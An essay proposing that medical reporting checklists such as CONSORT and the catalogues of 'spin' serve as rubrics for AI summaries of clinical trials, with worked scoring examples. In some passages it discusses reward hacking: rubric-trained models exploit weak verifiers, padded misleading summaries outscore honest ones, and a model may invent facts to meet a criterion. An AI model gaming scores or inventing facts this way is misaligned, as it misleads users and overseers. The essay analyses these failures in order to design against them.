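# Scientific reporting checklists as behavioural specifications for AI research assistants

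## Trial reports, spin, reporting checklists and behavioural specifications

A reporting checklist lists what a scientific paper should contain, such as how many people took part in a study and what the study was meant to measure. Medical researchers published the best-known one, for clinical trials, in 1996, and journals around the world have endorsed it. A behavioural specification, a newer kind of document, is a written statement of how an AI model should behave. A developer can use it to train, instruct or judge the model.

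Reporting checklists have become relevant to behavioural specifications for AI models because people now use these models to read medical research. In November 2026 OpenAI offered software developers versions of its models set up for healthcare, which can search a dedicated medical index and help applications find, compare and summarise evidence, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. A model's summary of a trial can mislead in the same ways as a human author's abstract, and medicine already has lists of those ways and of what a good report contains. Whether the lists can serve as rules for models depends a good deal on the details of both.

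### What a trial report contains

A randomised trial assigns participants to treatments by chance and compares their results. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in everything except the treatment, so a large difference at the end is probably due to the treatment. Before anyone sees the data, the researchers name a primary outcome, the result they designed the trial to test, and usually some secondary outcomes.

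In an invented trial of a heart drug, researchers give 500 patients the drug and 500 a placebo. The primary outcome is admission to hospital within a year, and 60 placebo patients (12%) and 50 drug patients (10%) are admitted. Researchers can accurately report the effect size, which is the difference between the groups, in two ways. The drug group's risk is 2 percentage points lower in absolute terms and 17% lower in relative terms, and the relative figure sounds much better.

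The 95% confidence interval shows how precise that estimate is. Researchers calculate it by a method that, over many repetitions of the trial, would give a range containing the true effect 95% of the time. Here it runs from about 6 points in the drug's favour to about 2 points against it. Since the range includes zero, the result is not statistically significant. The matching p-value is about 0.31: if the drug did nothing at all, a difference at least this large would still turn up in 31% of such trials, and by convention researchers call a result significant only when that figure is below 5%. (This does not mean that the drug has no effect. The interval is compatible with a useful drug and with a slightly harmful one, and the trial was too small to tell them apart.)

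Now suppose the researchers also measured ten secondary outcomes, and the drug group did significantly better on one of them, walking distance. If the drug does nothing and the ten outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one comes out significant is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. So the walking result is weak evidence, and it would be weaker still if the researchers wrote the paper as though walking distance had been the primary outcome from the start. This practice, called outcome switching, means reporting a different primary outcome from the one the trial was designed to test.

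Many readers would never find out, because people often base their first assessment of a study on its abstract, as Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues point out in *A new classification of spin in systematic reviews and meta-analyses was developed*. The title and abstract are often the only part that is free to read, and in some regions they may be all that health professionals can easily get. An abstract has room for a few hundred words, and its authors decide whether to use them on the hospital admissions or the walking.

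### Spin

Spin is reporting that makes a treatment look better than the results support, whether or not anyone intends it. Yavchitz and colleagues suggest several causes, including ignorance of scientific standards, imitation of older papers, unconscious prejudice and a wish to influence readers. Their definition doesn't depend on motive, so it applies to language models unchanged. It excludes abstracts that undersell a treatment or exaggerate its harms, partly because earlier work on spin had left such cases out.

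Yavchitz and colleagues studied spin in systematic reviews, which gather all the trials on a question and often pool their results in a meta-analysis. They identified 39 types of spin through a literature search and discussions among themselves, and sorted them into three groups. Of the 39 types, 26 can also occur in other kinds of study.

*Misleading reporting* is incomplete or inadequate reporting of the methods, results or other important information. One 2014 review included 36 trials, but only eight contributed to the pooled result for the primary outcome, and the abstract did not mention this. *Classification and prevalence of spin in abstracts of non-randomized studies* describes a single study whose authors called a switch between two drugs "well tolerated" in the abstract, although 45 of 116 patients had adverse events and 13 stopped treatment because of them.

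One example of *misleading interpretation* is a review of albumin, a protein solution that doctors give to seriously ill patients, which concluded that albumin was safe. The pooled estimate of the relative risk of death was 1.11, with a confidence interval from 0.95 to 1.28, or from 5% fewer deaths to 28% more. For patients with burns, the estimate was 1.76, with an interval from 0.91 to 2.78. Neither result was significant, and the review treated the lack of a significant harm as evidence of safety.

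*Inappropriate extrapolation* means extending a finding beyond what the study covered. One review examined biologic drugs for psoriasis as a class, but its conclusion was about the efficacy of one particular drug. Another common form is claiming that patients' disease improved on the basis of a laboratory measure, such as a blood marker.

The albumin case differs from the review of 36 trials in a way that matters for any checklist. In the latter, a fact was missing from the abstract, and adding it would have fixed the problem. The albumin review reported the correct relative risk and its interval, but its conclusion was still wrong.

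Yavchitz and colleagues also asked members of the Cochrane Collaboration, an international network that produces systematic reviews, to rank the 21 types of spin that can appear in an abstract by how likely each was to distort a reader's interpretation. The 122 who took part ranked recommendations for clinical practice that the findings do not support first, titles claiming an unsupported benefit second, and selective reporting of favourable outcomes third. This ranking is expert opinion, but Yavchitz and colleagues also cite an earlier study of readers, in which spin made clinicians more likely to rate a treatment as beneficial even though its effect on the primary outcome was not significant.

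In 2010, Isabelle Boutron and colleagues made the first systematic assessment of how common spin is. They looked at trials whose primary outcome was not statistically significant, where prior belief in a treatment has the most room to influence the writing. Yavchitz and colleagues report that Boutron's team found spin in about 60% of the abstracts' conclusions.

Khan, Lateef and colleagues (2019), in *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports*, applied the same method to heart research. They searched six prominent journals for the years 2015 to 2017, identified 229 trials with a standard parallel-group design and a clear primary outcome, and kept the 93 in which that outcome was not significant. Two reviewers read each report independently. They found spin in at least one section of 53 abstracts (57%, confidence interval 47% to 67%) and 62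 main texts (67%). In 13 abstracts the results focused on a significant secondary outcome, and in ten on a significant subgroup. In nine abstracts the conclusion was that the treatments were equivalent, which a failure to find a difference does not establish.

The 57% is a share of trials with a non-significant main result. Khan and colleagues did not examine the other 136 trials, so it is not the rate for trial abstracts in general. Most of the spin in the conclusions was also mild. Of the 41 abstract conclusions with spin, 30 received the lowest grade and five the highest, which they reserved for conclusions with no acknowledgement of the non-significant result, no expression of uncertainty and no call for further trials. Still, the spin appeared in some of the most selective journals in medicine, and Khan and colleagues found no significant association between industry funding and the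 level of spin.

They also measured how well the two reviewers agreed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement ranged from 0.64 for the results section of the abstract to 0.79 for the results section of the main text. That is decent, but the reviewers still disagreed some of the time despite a shared definition and a briefing, so any machine trained on their labels will learn from slightly inconsistent judgements.

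Rates of spin in systematic reviews vary widely with the sample. One team found at least one type of spin in 34 of 100 reviews, according to Scimex's *How to find and fix 'spin' in research summarising the science*. *The presence of spin is commonly found in the abstracts* reports it in 12 of 16 reviews on robot-assisted partial knee replacement.

### CONSORT, CONSORT for Abstracts and PRISMA

Missing information is the older concern, and medicine addresses it mainly through reporting guidelines. Simera, Moher and colleagues (2010) explain in *Transparent and accurate reporting increases reliability, utility, and impact of your research* that a reporting guideline sets out, usually as a checklist, the minimum information readers need for a clear account of what researchers did and found. By 2010 the EQUATOR Network, which promotes these guidelines, had more than 90 in its library, each for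 a particular kind of study.

The reporting checklist for randomised trials is CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), which its developers revised in 2001, 2010 and, most recently, 2025. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, began the latest revision by drawing up a list of possible changes from published comments on the old version and evidence about reporting. They then ran a Delphi survey, in which participants rate proposals over several rounds. The 317 participants in the first round, 303 in the second and 290 in the third rated how strongly they agreed that each item belonged on the checklist. Statisticians, methodologists and epidemiologists were by far the largest group, with 198 participants, and 17 participants were patient representatives. Thirty invited experts then discussed the items at a two-day online meeting in March 2023. They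 held anonymous polls where opinions differed but set no threshold for agreement. A small executive group worked out the wording in Oxford the following month.

The new version has 30 items. Seven are additions, among them how the researchers assessed harms, how they handled missing data and what conflicts of interest the authors have. Several items have lettered parts, so a checker working down the page meets 42 separate entries. Many concern the mechanics of the trial, such as who generated the random sequence and who had access to it. A summary of the findings draws on a much shorter list, which looks like this for the invented heart drug:

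| Item | What authors should report | In the heart-drug trial |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | The outcomes as specified in advance, with measure and time point | Admission within a year was primary, walking distance secondary |
| 26 | Numbers analysed, each group's result, the effect size and its precision; absolute and relative effects for yes-or-no outcomes | 60 of 500 against 50 of 500; 2 points lower (from 6 lower to 2 higher); relative risk 17% lower |
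| 27 | All harms in each group | Side effects on the drug and on placebo |
| 28 | Any other analyses, with planned ones marked off from afterthoughts | A subgroup in which the drug seemed to work |
| 29 | An interpretation that fits the results | No claim that the drug prevents admissions |
| 30 | The trial's limitations | Too few admissions for a precise answer; ten secondary outcomes |

The discussion section consists of items 29 and 30. Item 29 reads "Interpretation consistent with results, balancing benefits and harms, and considering other relevant evidence". Item 30 covers "sources of potential bias, imprecision, generalisability" and, where it applies, the number of analyses. Item 29 bears most directly on spin, and it is a different sort of requirement from item 26. Anyone can check whether a confidence interval is reported, but a checker has to understand the results to judge whether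 an interpretation is consistent with them.

Hopewell and colleagues cite a Cochrane review of 50 evaluations, covering 16,604 trials, in which journals that endorsed the CONSORT guideline had more complete reporting of 25 of 27 CONSORT items than journals that did not. They add that nobody can prove the endorsement caused the difference (careful journals may attract careful authors). They also warn against using CONSORT 2025 to assess the quality of trials, which is also some reason not to use it to score summaries.

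The main CONSORT checklist has one item for the abstract, which asks for a structured summary of the design, methods, results and conclusions. CONSORT for Abstracts is a separate, shorter checklist for that part of the paper. It predates the 2025 revision of the main checklist, and Hopewell and colleagues recommend that authors keep using the existing version until its developers have aligned it with the new checklist. CONSORT for Abstracts is arguably the closer model for AI summaries, since writing an abstract and writing a summary both require choosing what to keep.

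PRISMA, or Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic Reviews and Meta-analyses, extends the approach to papers that combine many studies. An AI research assistant will often do something similar when it answers a medical question from a dozen papers. However, Yavchitz and colleagues, who compiled the catalogue of spin, note that PRISMA provides only limited guidance on interpreting results. They were well placed to judge this, since three of them, David Moher, Isabelle Boutron and Asbjørn Hróbjartsson, also worked on CONSORT 2025, the leading checklist.

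### Behavioural specifications

AI developers have their own written standards. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which it first published in 2024 and has revised many times since. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) described most of the text as direct instructions to the model and said it was training its models to align with them.

A developer can use such a document for training, instruction or audit. In training, people or another model score sample answers against the written rules, and the developer adjusts the model so that higher-scoring answers become more likely. Instruction needs no training. For example, a company that builds a literature-search tool can write its rules into the text that the model receives with every request. In an audit, someone tests a finished model against the document. Guo and Wolfe (2026) published tests of this kind for OpenAI's models in *Introducing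 Model Spec Evals*. Training and audit both work best when the rules break down into criteria, meaning single requirements that a checker can mark as met or not met, and a reporting checklist is already in roughly that form.

Rules in a specification can also differ in rank, and the 2025 edition has five levels of authority. Root rules rank highest, and nobody can override them in conversation. System rules come next, and only OpenAI can change them. Developer rules, user rules and guidelines follow in that order, and a model may set a guideline aside on just a hint from the context. OpenAI wrote that it preferred to put as many instructions as possible at the guideline level. The choice of level would matter a lot for a rule about reporting trials. If "give the primary outcome first" were only a guideline, a drug company's request for an upbeat paragraph might be enough to override it.

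The current edition of the Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the five values that organise its guidance: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Under honesty and transparency, a model should give a true account of its knowledge, actions and doubts, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Care includes following relevant professional norms and doing reliable work. An August 2026 update had already clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

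Much of this applies to summaries of research. CONSORT is clearly a professional norm, and a user who asks why the heart drug prevents admissions is relying on an unsupported premise. But honesty, described this way, mostly concerns the model and its own knowledge. Spin is a mismatch between a claim and the study behind it, so a model could be candid about its own uncertainty and still repeat the albumin paper's conclusion word for word. Such a general value also doesn't settle whether a two-sentence summary needs the confidence interval.

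According to *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI's rival Anthropic similarly guides the behaviour of its Claude models with a set of written principles it calls a constitution. In the same report, OpenAI admits that its current models do not yet fully follow the updated Model Spec and says it is exploring new training methods to improve this.

The October revision also removed most of the Spec's detailed guidance on style, relying less on itemised rules and more on judgement. A model needs good examples to learn judgement, but Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who has followed the Spec through several versions, objects in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so fail to teach the model what to do in difficult cases. One such case is a trial that missed its primary outcome but has one attractive secondary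 result, which cardiologists writing for the leading journals get wrong about half the time.

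## The case for using reporting checklists as specifications

If a developer who wants honest summaries of trials tells a model only to be accurate, two checkers may well disagree about whether the model has followed that instruction. The albumin review reported its main figures correctly, so one checker might pass a summary that repeated its claims, while another would fail it because the figures don't support the review's conclusion.

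CONSORT for Abstracts is more definite. For the primary outcome, an abstract should give a result for each group, the effect size and its precision. In the heart-drug trial, that means the two admission rates, the difference between them and its confidence interval. Checkers who disagree about whether a summary includes those numbers can settle it by looking for them in the text.

The list was also developed through a better process than a single company is likely to use. Hopewell, Clarke and colleagues (2008), in *CONSORT for Reporting Randomized Controlled Trials in Journal and Conference Abstracts*, report that they invited 109 people with an interest in trial reporting to rate 27 candidate items over three rounds, and about 60% responded. In January 2007, 26 people, including trialists, statisticians and journal editors, met in Canada to decide which items to keep. An AI company can't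 loosen the resulting list when its model does badly. OpenAI, by contrast, can rewrite its Model Spec at any time, and did so in October.

A public checklist also makes outside audits easy. A university department or a patients' group needs only the summary, the original paper and the checklist, not the company's cooperation. It can also audit rival models against the same checklist, which would be awkward with the companies' own specifications because those differ.

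Each item also comes with an example of good reporting and a reason, often with evidence. A developer starting from scratch would have to rediscover these. The item on funding, for instance, cites a review in which studies paid for by drug companies had about four times the odds of favouring the sponsor. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) also recommends giving both absolute and relative effects, because clinicians and lay people tend to overestimate a treatment's effect when they see only the relative figure.

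The list is also short enough to use. Its developers found that 250 to 300 words could cover every item, a reasonable length for a model's answer about one trial. A two-sentence summary can't cover them all, so a specification would have to state which items to keep when the user wants something shorter. The primary result and an honest conclusion are the obvious candidates.

### Turning items into criteria

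Studies that use the abstract checklist differ in how many items they include. *Assessing the reporting quality of adult neuro-oncology protocols, abstracts, and trials* scores abstracts out of 17, and *Reporting quality and spin in abstracts of randomized clinical trials*, on gum treatment and heart disease, scores them out of 15. The 2008 original has 17 items, but only 16 apply to journal abstracts because contact details for the corresponding author are required only in conference abstracts. The 15-item version also leaves out trial status, such as whether a trial is still running or stopped early.

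The existing CONSORT checklist for abstracts is the natural starting point. Researchers have had years of practice in scoring abstracts with it, and the main CONSORT 2025 statement still recommends it for now, although the 2025 explanatory paper has an updated table of 14 items for journal abstracts that leaves out the title and trial status.

Some of the work of turning checklists into specifications is already done. *Professional medical writing support and the reporting quality* uses scores for 463 trial reports from five leading journals, based on checklist items rewritten as yes-or-no questions. One question is whether the title explicitly identifies the trial as randomised. A model can answer a question like this as easily as a person can.

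However, the wording of an item is sometimes too vague to use. The conclusions item reads only "General interpretation of the results". All 36 abstracts in the neuro-oncology study met it, but only 3 of 24 did in the study of gum treatment. The samples differ, so part of the gap may be real, but the more likely explanation is that one team checked whether the abstract gave an interpretation and the other checked whether the interpretation was right.

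The explanatory text settles the question by specifying that conclusions should be consistent with the results reported in the abstract, avoid over-generalisation and balance benefits against harms. *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models* (2025), which turned the items into prompts, also found some of the published wordings unclear, even for a human annotator, and went back to the original definitions for detail. A specification should therefore include the explanation with each item.

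For the item on the primary result, the translation might go like this:

1. Split the item into single requirements, since one yes or no can't cover several. The summary must give each group's result, the effect size and the confidence interval.
2. Require the figures to match the paper. CONSORT can mostly take this for granted, because authors have their own data in front of them, but a model may misread a table or invent a number.
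3. State what the model should do if the paper doesn't give the figure.
4. Fill in the facts of the particular trial, so that the checker has something definite to look for, such as "gives 10% for the drug and 12% for placebo".

Step 3 matters more for a model than for an author, because authors know how they assigned their patients, while a model has only the source. If the source doesn't describe the method but the specification requires it, the easiest way for the model to comply is to invent one. The criterion should therefore read "describes how the researchers allocated participants, or says that the source does not report it". A model fails if it says nothing about allocation, invents a method, or wrongly says the source does not report one. Hopewell and colleagues similarly encourage authors, in CONSORT 2025, to acknowledge when they did not do something.

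Such notices would be common if the model read only abstracts. The 2008 paper cites a review of 494 oncology conference abstracts, nine of which described how the researchers concealed the allocation. In another review, 107 trials reported data on adverse events in the full paper, but only 66 mentioned harms in the title or abstract. The notice therefore has to say exactly which source lacks the information. For the other 41 trials, it should say "the abstract does not report harms", because "the trial did not report harms" would be false.

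The resulting criteria fall into three kinds. A presence criterion requires a summary to include something, an absence criterion requires it to leave something out, and a consistency criterion requires two statements to agree.

| Kind | What the summary must do |
|---|---|
| Presence | Identify the trial as randomised; give its design and objective |
| Presence | Describe the participants and setting, the treatment in each group and the primary outcome |
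| Presence | Say how the researchers allocated participants and who was blinded (unaware of the assignments) |
| Presence | Give the numbers randomised and analysed in each group, and the trial's status |
| Presence | Give the primary result with its effect size and precision, and the important harms |
| Presence | Give the registration number and the source of funding |
| Absence | Make no claim that is missing from the full paper |
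| Absence | Avoid generalising beyond what the trial studied |
| Absence | Avoid picking out only the significant secondary outcomes or subgroups |
| Absence | Avoid treating a non-significant difference as proof of equivalence |
| Consistency | Draw a conclusion that agrees with the primary result |
| Consistency | Balance benefits and harms in the conclusion |

Fifteen of the 16 journal items are presence criteria. The exception is the conclusions item, which requires a conclusion that agrees with the results and does not over-generalise. The other absence criteria come from the explanatory papers. For example, Hopewell and colleagues (2025) warn against selectively reporting significant secondary outcomes and against reading a non-significant result as equivalence.

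Presence, absence and consistency criteria overlap somewhat, since a claim that appears in the summary but not in the paper is also inconsistent with the paper. Separating them is still useful because they have different weaknesses. A model can meet any presence criterion by adding words, and an empty summary meets every absence criterion. Consistency criteria are harder to meet with such shortcuts. They also depend on the presence criteria, because a reader who has only the summary can't check its conclusion against the primary result unless the summary includes that result.

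### Scoring a breast cancer abstract

*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes two versions of an abstract used in its experiments on how language models respond to spin. The original describes a trial of 400 postmenopausal women with advanced breast cancer. Boutron's team wrote the version without spin for an earlier study, keeping it within 25 words of the original's length and replacing the drugs' names with "treatment A" and "comparator B".

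The primary outcome was time to progression (how long patients went before their cancer got worse). The hazard ratio was 0.92, so the cancer progressed at an estimated 8% lower rate on treatment A. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.74 to 1.14 (a 26% lower rate to a 14% higher one) and the p-value was 0.43, so the trial did not show that A was better.

Both versions report these figures correctly, but the spun version concludes that A was "at least as effective" as B, with results "slightly favoring treatment A", and calls A an additional treatment option. It also omits a secondary outcome, time to treatment failure, on which the groups did not differ significantly. The rewritten version includes that outcome and concludes that A was not more effective.

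"At least as effective" could be a fair conclusion in a non-inferiority trial, in which researchers decide beforehand how much worse a new treatment may be and still be acceptable. If they had set the limit at a hazard ratio of 1.25, an interval ending at 1.14 would fall within it. Neither version mentions such a design or limit. The 2025 table for abstracts requires authors to state whether they were testing for superiority, equivalence or non-inferiority. Here, that one presence criterion would give a checker much of the information needed to judge the conclusion.

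A rubric is a set of weighted criteria for scoring a model's answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, calculate the score as

$$r=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j c_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

where $k$ is the number of criteria, $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The verifier, which is the model or program that checks the answer, supplies each $c_j$. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a version with negative weights for undesirable properties, and an answer earns that part of the score by avoiding them. For an absence criterion the two methods come to the same thing. "Avoids claiming equivalence" with a weight of 1 has the same effect as "claims equivalence" with a weight of −1.

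Suppose that a model had written both abstracts as summaries of the full paper. Boutron's team removed the title and registration number, which leaves 14 of the 16 journal items. On a strict reading, the scores are:

| Item | Spun | Rewritten | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial design | 1 | 1 | Parallel groups |
| Objective | 1 | 1 | Compares efficacy and tolerability |
| Interventions | 1 | 1 | Named, apart from the masking |
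| Primary outcome | 1 | 1 | Time to progression |
| Primary result | 1 | 1 | Both medians, hazard ratio and interval |
| Participants and setting | 0 | 0 | No setting |
| Allocation | 0 | 0 | No method |
| Blinding | 0 | 0 | "Double-blind" doesn't specify who |
| Numbers randomised | 0 | 0 | No figure for each group |
| Numbers analysed | 0 | 0 | No figure for each group |
| Trial status | 0 | 0 | Not stated |
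| Harms | 0 | 0 | "Well tolerated" names no side effect |
| Funding | 0 | 0 | Not stated |
| Conclusion consistent with results | 0 | 1 | "At least as effective" against "not more effective" |
| **Total** | **5** | **6** | |

With equal weights, the spun version scores 5/14 (36%) and the rewritten one 6/14 (43%). The misleading conclusion lowers the score by 7 percentage points, the same as leaving out the funder. If the verifier used only the short wording of the conclusions item, both versions would pass it by giving "a general interpretation", and both would score 43%.

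A few of these marks are debatable. A lenient checker would accept "double-blind", and a checker could calculate the group sizes from the rewritten version, where 73 deaths (35.4%) imply 206 women on A and 65 deaths (33.5%) imply 194 on B. Even the rewritten conclusion is a little too strong, because the interval is compatible with a 26% lower rate of progression. "Not shown to be more effective" would be safer than "not more effective".

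The problem is worse if the model keeps the misleading conclusion and adds the eight missing facts. This padded summary scores 13/14, or 93%, more than twice as much as the honest one. Giving the conclusion more weight helps. If the conclusion has weight $W$ and each of the other 13 items has weight 1, the padded summary scores $13/(13+W)$ and the honest one $(5+W)/(13+W)$, so the honest summary scores higher only when $W$ is greater than 8. Gunjal and colleagues give "essential" criteria a weight of 1.0 and "optional" ones 0.3. With those weights, even if the conclusion were the only essential item and all the others were optional, the padded summary would score 80% and the honest one 51%.

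The alternative is to make consistency a condition of passing. The score becomes $r'=g\,r$, where $g$ is 1 if the summary meets every consistency criterion and 0 otherwise. Here the only one scored is agreement between the conclusion and the results:

| Summary | Equal weights | Consistency as a condition |
|---|---|---|
| Spun | 36% | 0% |
| Spun, with the eight missing facts | 93% | 0% |
| Rewritten | 43% | 43% |
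| Rewritten, with the eight missing facts | 100% | 100% |

Now the ranking is right, and the honest summaries are still ranked by completeness. But a single judgement decides whether a summary gets any score, so a verifier that misjudges conclusions would make large scoring errors. In training, a model also has little to learn from if nearly all its attempts score zero. A developer might reasonably use the strict condition for audits and a large deduction for training.

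### Evidence from training on checklists and rubrics

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model towards higher-scoring answers, works well in mathematics and coding, where a program can often check the answer. A trial summary has no single right answer, but rubrics are one way to score it. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) treats rubrics as both a complement to exact checks and a substitute for them, and cites work in which combining the two did better than either alone.

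*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest comparison between checklists and other ways of scoring. A large model wrote a checklist for each of 130,000 real user instructions. A judge model then scored pairs of answers item by item, with help from small programs where a program could check the item. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair.

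Checklist training was the only method tested in the paper that improved the model on all five benchmarks. On InFoBench, which measures how many of a user's requirements an answer meets, it raised the score from 78.1 to 84.1. Training on the same judge's overall scores, given without a checklist, lowered the InFoBench score to 76.1, so the checklist itself seems to have made the difference. The paper's title is a bit too sweeping, though, because training with a leading reward model, built to predict which answer people would prefer, scored much higher on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness (44.8 against 36.2).

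They also found that checklists worked better when the large model first looked at flawed answers and listed the ways they could fail than when it worked from the instruction alone. This favours criteria that came from known errors, as many of CONSORT's did. For requirements about an answer's content, combining the judge with programs raised the rate of full compliance from 60.0% to 66.4%, while using either one alone lowered it slightly. A CONSORT rubric would divide naturally between the two, with programs checking that the numbers match and a model judging the conclusion.

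Gunjal and colleagues collected about 20,000 medical questions, had a model write a rubric for each from a reference answer, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the rubric scores. They tested it on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. The best rubric method scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training with a single overall rating.

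In a further experiment they trained directly on 3,500 of the HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others. The model scored 34.8% after training with the physicians' rubrics, against 23.9% with a simple overall rating. Rubrics written by a model with access to reference answers did about as well, at 35.9%, but those written without the answers led to a score of 32.0%. Expert knowledge helped, whether it came from the physicians' criteria or from the reference answers used to write the rubrics.

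Some of these gains may come from learning what GPT-4o-mini scores highly, because in the main comparison it judged the answers in both training and testing. Mahmoud and colleagues show that models trained on rubrics exploit weak verifiers. But the best method also gained 7% on a multiple-choice science test, where the choice of judge hardly matters, which suggests that at least part of the improvement was real. Both teams trained small models that are now much less capable than the best current ones, and the gains may be different for stronger models.

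Gunjal and colleagues found that using a fixed list of generic criteria for every question, such as being concise and containing correct information, worked less well than writing a rubric for each question. CONSORT is also a fixed list, but randomised trials resemble one another far more than medical questions do, and nearly every item has a definite answer in a particular paper. Once a developer has filled in those answers, "gives the primary result" becomes "gives a hazard ratio of 0.92, with an interval from 0.74 to 1.14", which is as specific as anything in the successful rubrics.

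Nobody seems to have published the obvious experiment of training or instructing a summariser with CONSORT items and comparing it with one told only to be accurate. The proposal draws on separate literatures: medical researchers have scored abstracts with CONSORT, and AI researchers have trained models on other lists. The closest study to combining the two is *Can ChatGPT assist authors with abstract writing in medical journals?*, which used CONSORT for Abstracts to grade abstracts that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote for 62 trials. GPT-4 reported the primary outcome in 56% of its abstracts, while the human authors reported it in 97% of theirs. GPT-4 never described the method of randomisation. Both models are several generations old, and current ones may do much better without a checklist, so a fair test of the proposal would have to measure that first.

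## The objection that checklists guide writers and do not measure quality

Scoring the breast cancer abstract meant using a guide for writers as a measuring tool. Researchers often do this, but *Reporting guideline checklists are not quality evaluation forms* (Logullo, MacCarthy and colleagues, 2020) argues against turning the checklists into scores. The paper comes from the UK centre of the EQUATOR Network, which promotes reporting checklists.

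One difficulty is choosing a pass mark. A reporting checklist sets minimum requirements, so strictly speaking a good report should meet all of them, but almost no published paper does. Researchers who accept less choose different cut-offs. One study might call a paper well reported if it meets 70% of the items, while another might require 80%. Researchers also mark the items differently. Some use yes or no, others add "partially reported", and a few rate each item on a five-point scale.

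A checklist score also depends on how the checker counts items that don't apply. Suppose a summary meets 10 of the 16 journal items in CONSORT for Abstracts, and two of the other six don't apply to the trial. The summary scores 71% if the checker leaves those two out, 75% if they count as met and 63% if they count as missed. With a pass mark of 70%, the same summary passes under the first two methods and fails under the third. The developers of TRIPOD, a guideline for studies of prediction models, found that items with phrases such as "if applicable" were among the hardest to score.

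Designers of quality-of-life questionnaires test whether a questionnaire measures what it should, covers the whole concept, and gives the same result when different assessors use it. As far as Logullo and colleagues know, nobody developing a reporting checklist has done this, so checklist scores might measure quality well, but there is no evidence that they do. This is a stronger argument than the one from the developers' intentions, because a tool made for one purpose sometimes serves another.

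Puljak (2019) makes the same argument from experience in *Reporting checklists are used as measurement tools for assessing quality*. Puljak and a colleague had used CONSORT for Abstracts to score abstracts from seven anaesthesiology journals. Critics complained that the total score weighted every item equally and that the study didn't measure agreement between assessors, and Puljak conceded both points.

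CONSORT developers Schulz, Altman and Moher (2010) wrote in *CONSORT 2010 statement* that it was not appropriate to use the checklist to construct a "quality score". Some reviews still do so. *Application of Positive Psychology in Digital Interventions* adds up CONSORT items to a maximum of 34 and treats a higher total as a sign of methodological quality. *Systematic Review on Efficacy, Effectiveness, and Safety of Pitavastatin in Dyslipidemia* awards 0, 0.5 or 1 per item for the same purpose. Hopewell and colleagues do encourage readers to use CONSORT 2025 to appraise a trial's reporting, but this is narrower than appraising the trial itself.

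### A complete report of a bad trial

Suppose a second team tests the heart drug, again with 500 patients in each group. The nurses who enrol patients can see the allocation list, so they could steer sicker patients towards the placebo. The doctors who decide on hospital admissions know who is taking the drug. A hundred patients in the drug group stop taking it, and the team drops them from the analysis.

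Of the remaining 400 drug patients, 30 (7.5%) are admitted to hospital, compared with 60 of the 500 on placebo (12%). The difference of 4.5 percentage points is statistically significant (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.3). However, 20 of the 100 excluded patients are also admitted. Including them gives the drug group 50 admissions among 500 patients (10%), and the difference falls to 2 points, the same non-significant result as in the first trial.

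This team can still write a report that meets every item in CONSORT 2025, even though nobody should rely on the trial. The checklist has items on whether the enrolling staff had access to the allocation sequence, who was blinded, which patients the analysis included, and how many patients each group lost and why. The team can meet all of them by reporting truthfully what it did.

A weak trial can score well on CONSORT if it is fully reported, but that isn't a fault in the checklist. Schulz and colleagues explain that the items should elicit what the researchers did, without judging what they should have done. Complete reporting is useful here because it lets a careful reader see the weaknesses and discount the result. A sound trial can also get a low score if the team conceals the allocation list properly but forgets to report it.

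Honest interpretation is separate from both sound methods and complete reporting. If the second team concludes that the exclusions and the lack of blinding could explain the difference, it has interpreted an unsound trial honestly. The padded breast cancer summary was nearly complete but misleading. CONSORT's developers reworded the interpretation item in 2010 because they were concerned that conclusions frequently misrepresented the results, but it remained one of 25 items.

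A model can't fix a trial's flaws by summarising it well. It can write a complete summary with an honest conclusion, which for the second heart trial has to include a warning about the flaws. Researchers judge such flaws with other instruments, such as the Cochrane Risk of Bias tool, using the facts that a complete report provides. A developer who wants the model to assess trials as well as summarise them should add questions from one of those tools, because CONSORT doesn't contain them.

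### What happened when journals adopted checklists

If the checklists are guidance for writing, it is fair to ask whether they improve the writing. The Cochrane review of CONSORT endorsement is the largest body of evidence, and the details are less impressive than the headline of 25 improvements out of 27. Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012), in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, summarise it. Only five of the 25 were statistically significant, at a strict 1% level. One was a total score, and the other four were individual items:

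- Papers in endorsing journals were 81% more likely to describe how the researchers concealed the allocation (99% confidence interval 25% to 161%).
- They were 61% more likely to explain the sample size.
- They were 59% more likely to describe how the researchers generated the random sequence.
- They were 7% more likely to give an adequate scientific rationale.

None of these four items concerns the interpretation of results, which is where spin does most of its damage.

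"Endorsement" could also mean as little as a line in a journal's instructions to authors. *Impact of a short version of the CONSORT checklist for peer reviewers* cites a 2014 survey in which 106 of 168 journals mentioned CONSORT but only 38 of them required a completed checklist. None of the evaluations in the Cochrane review was a randomised experiment.

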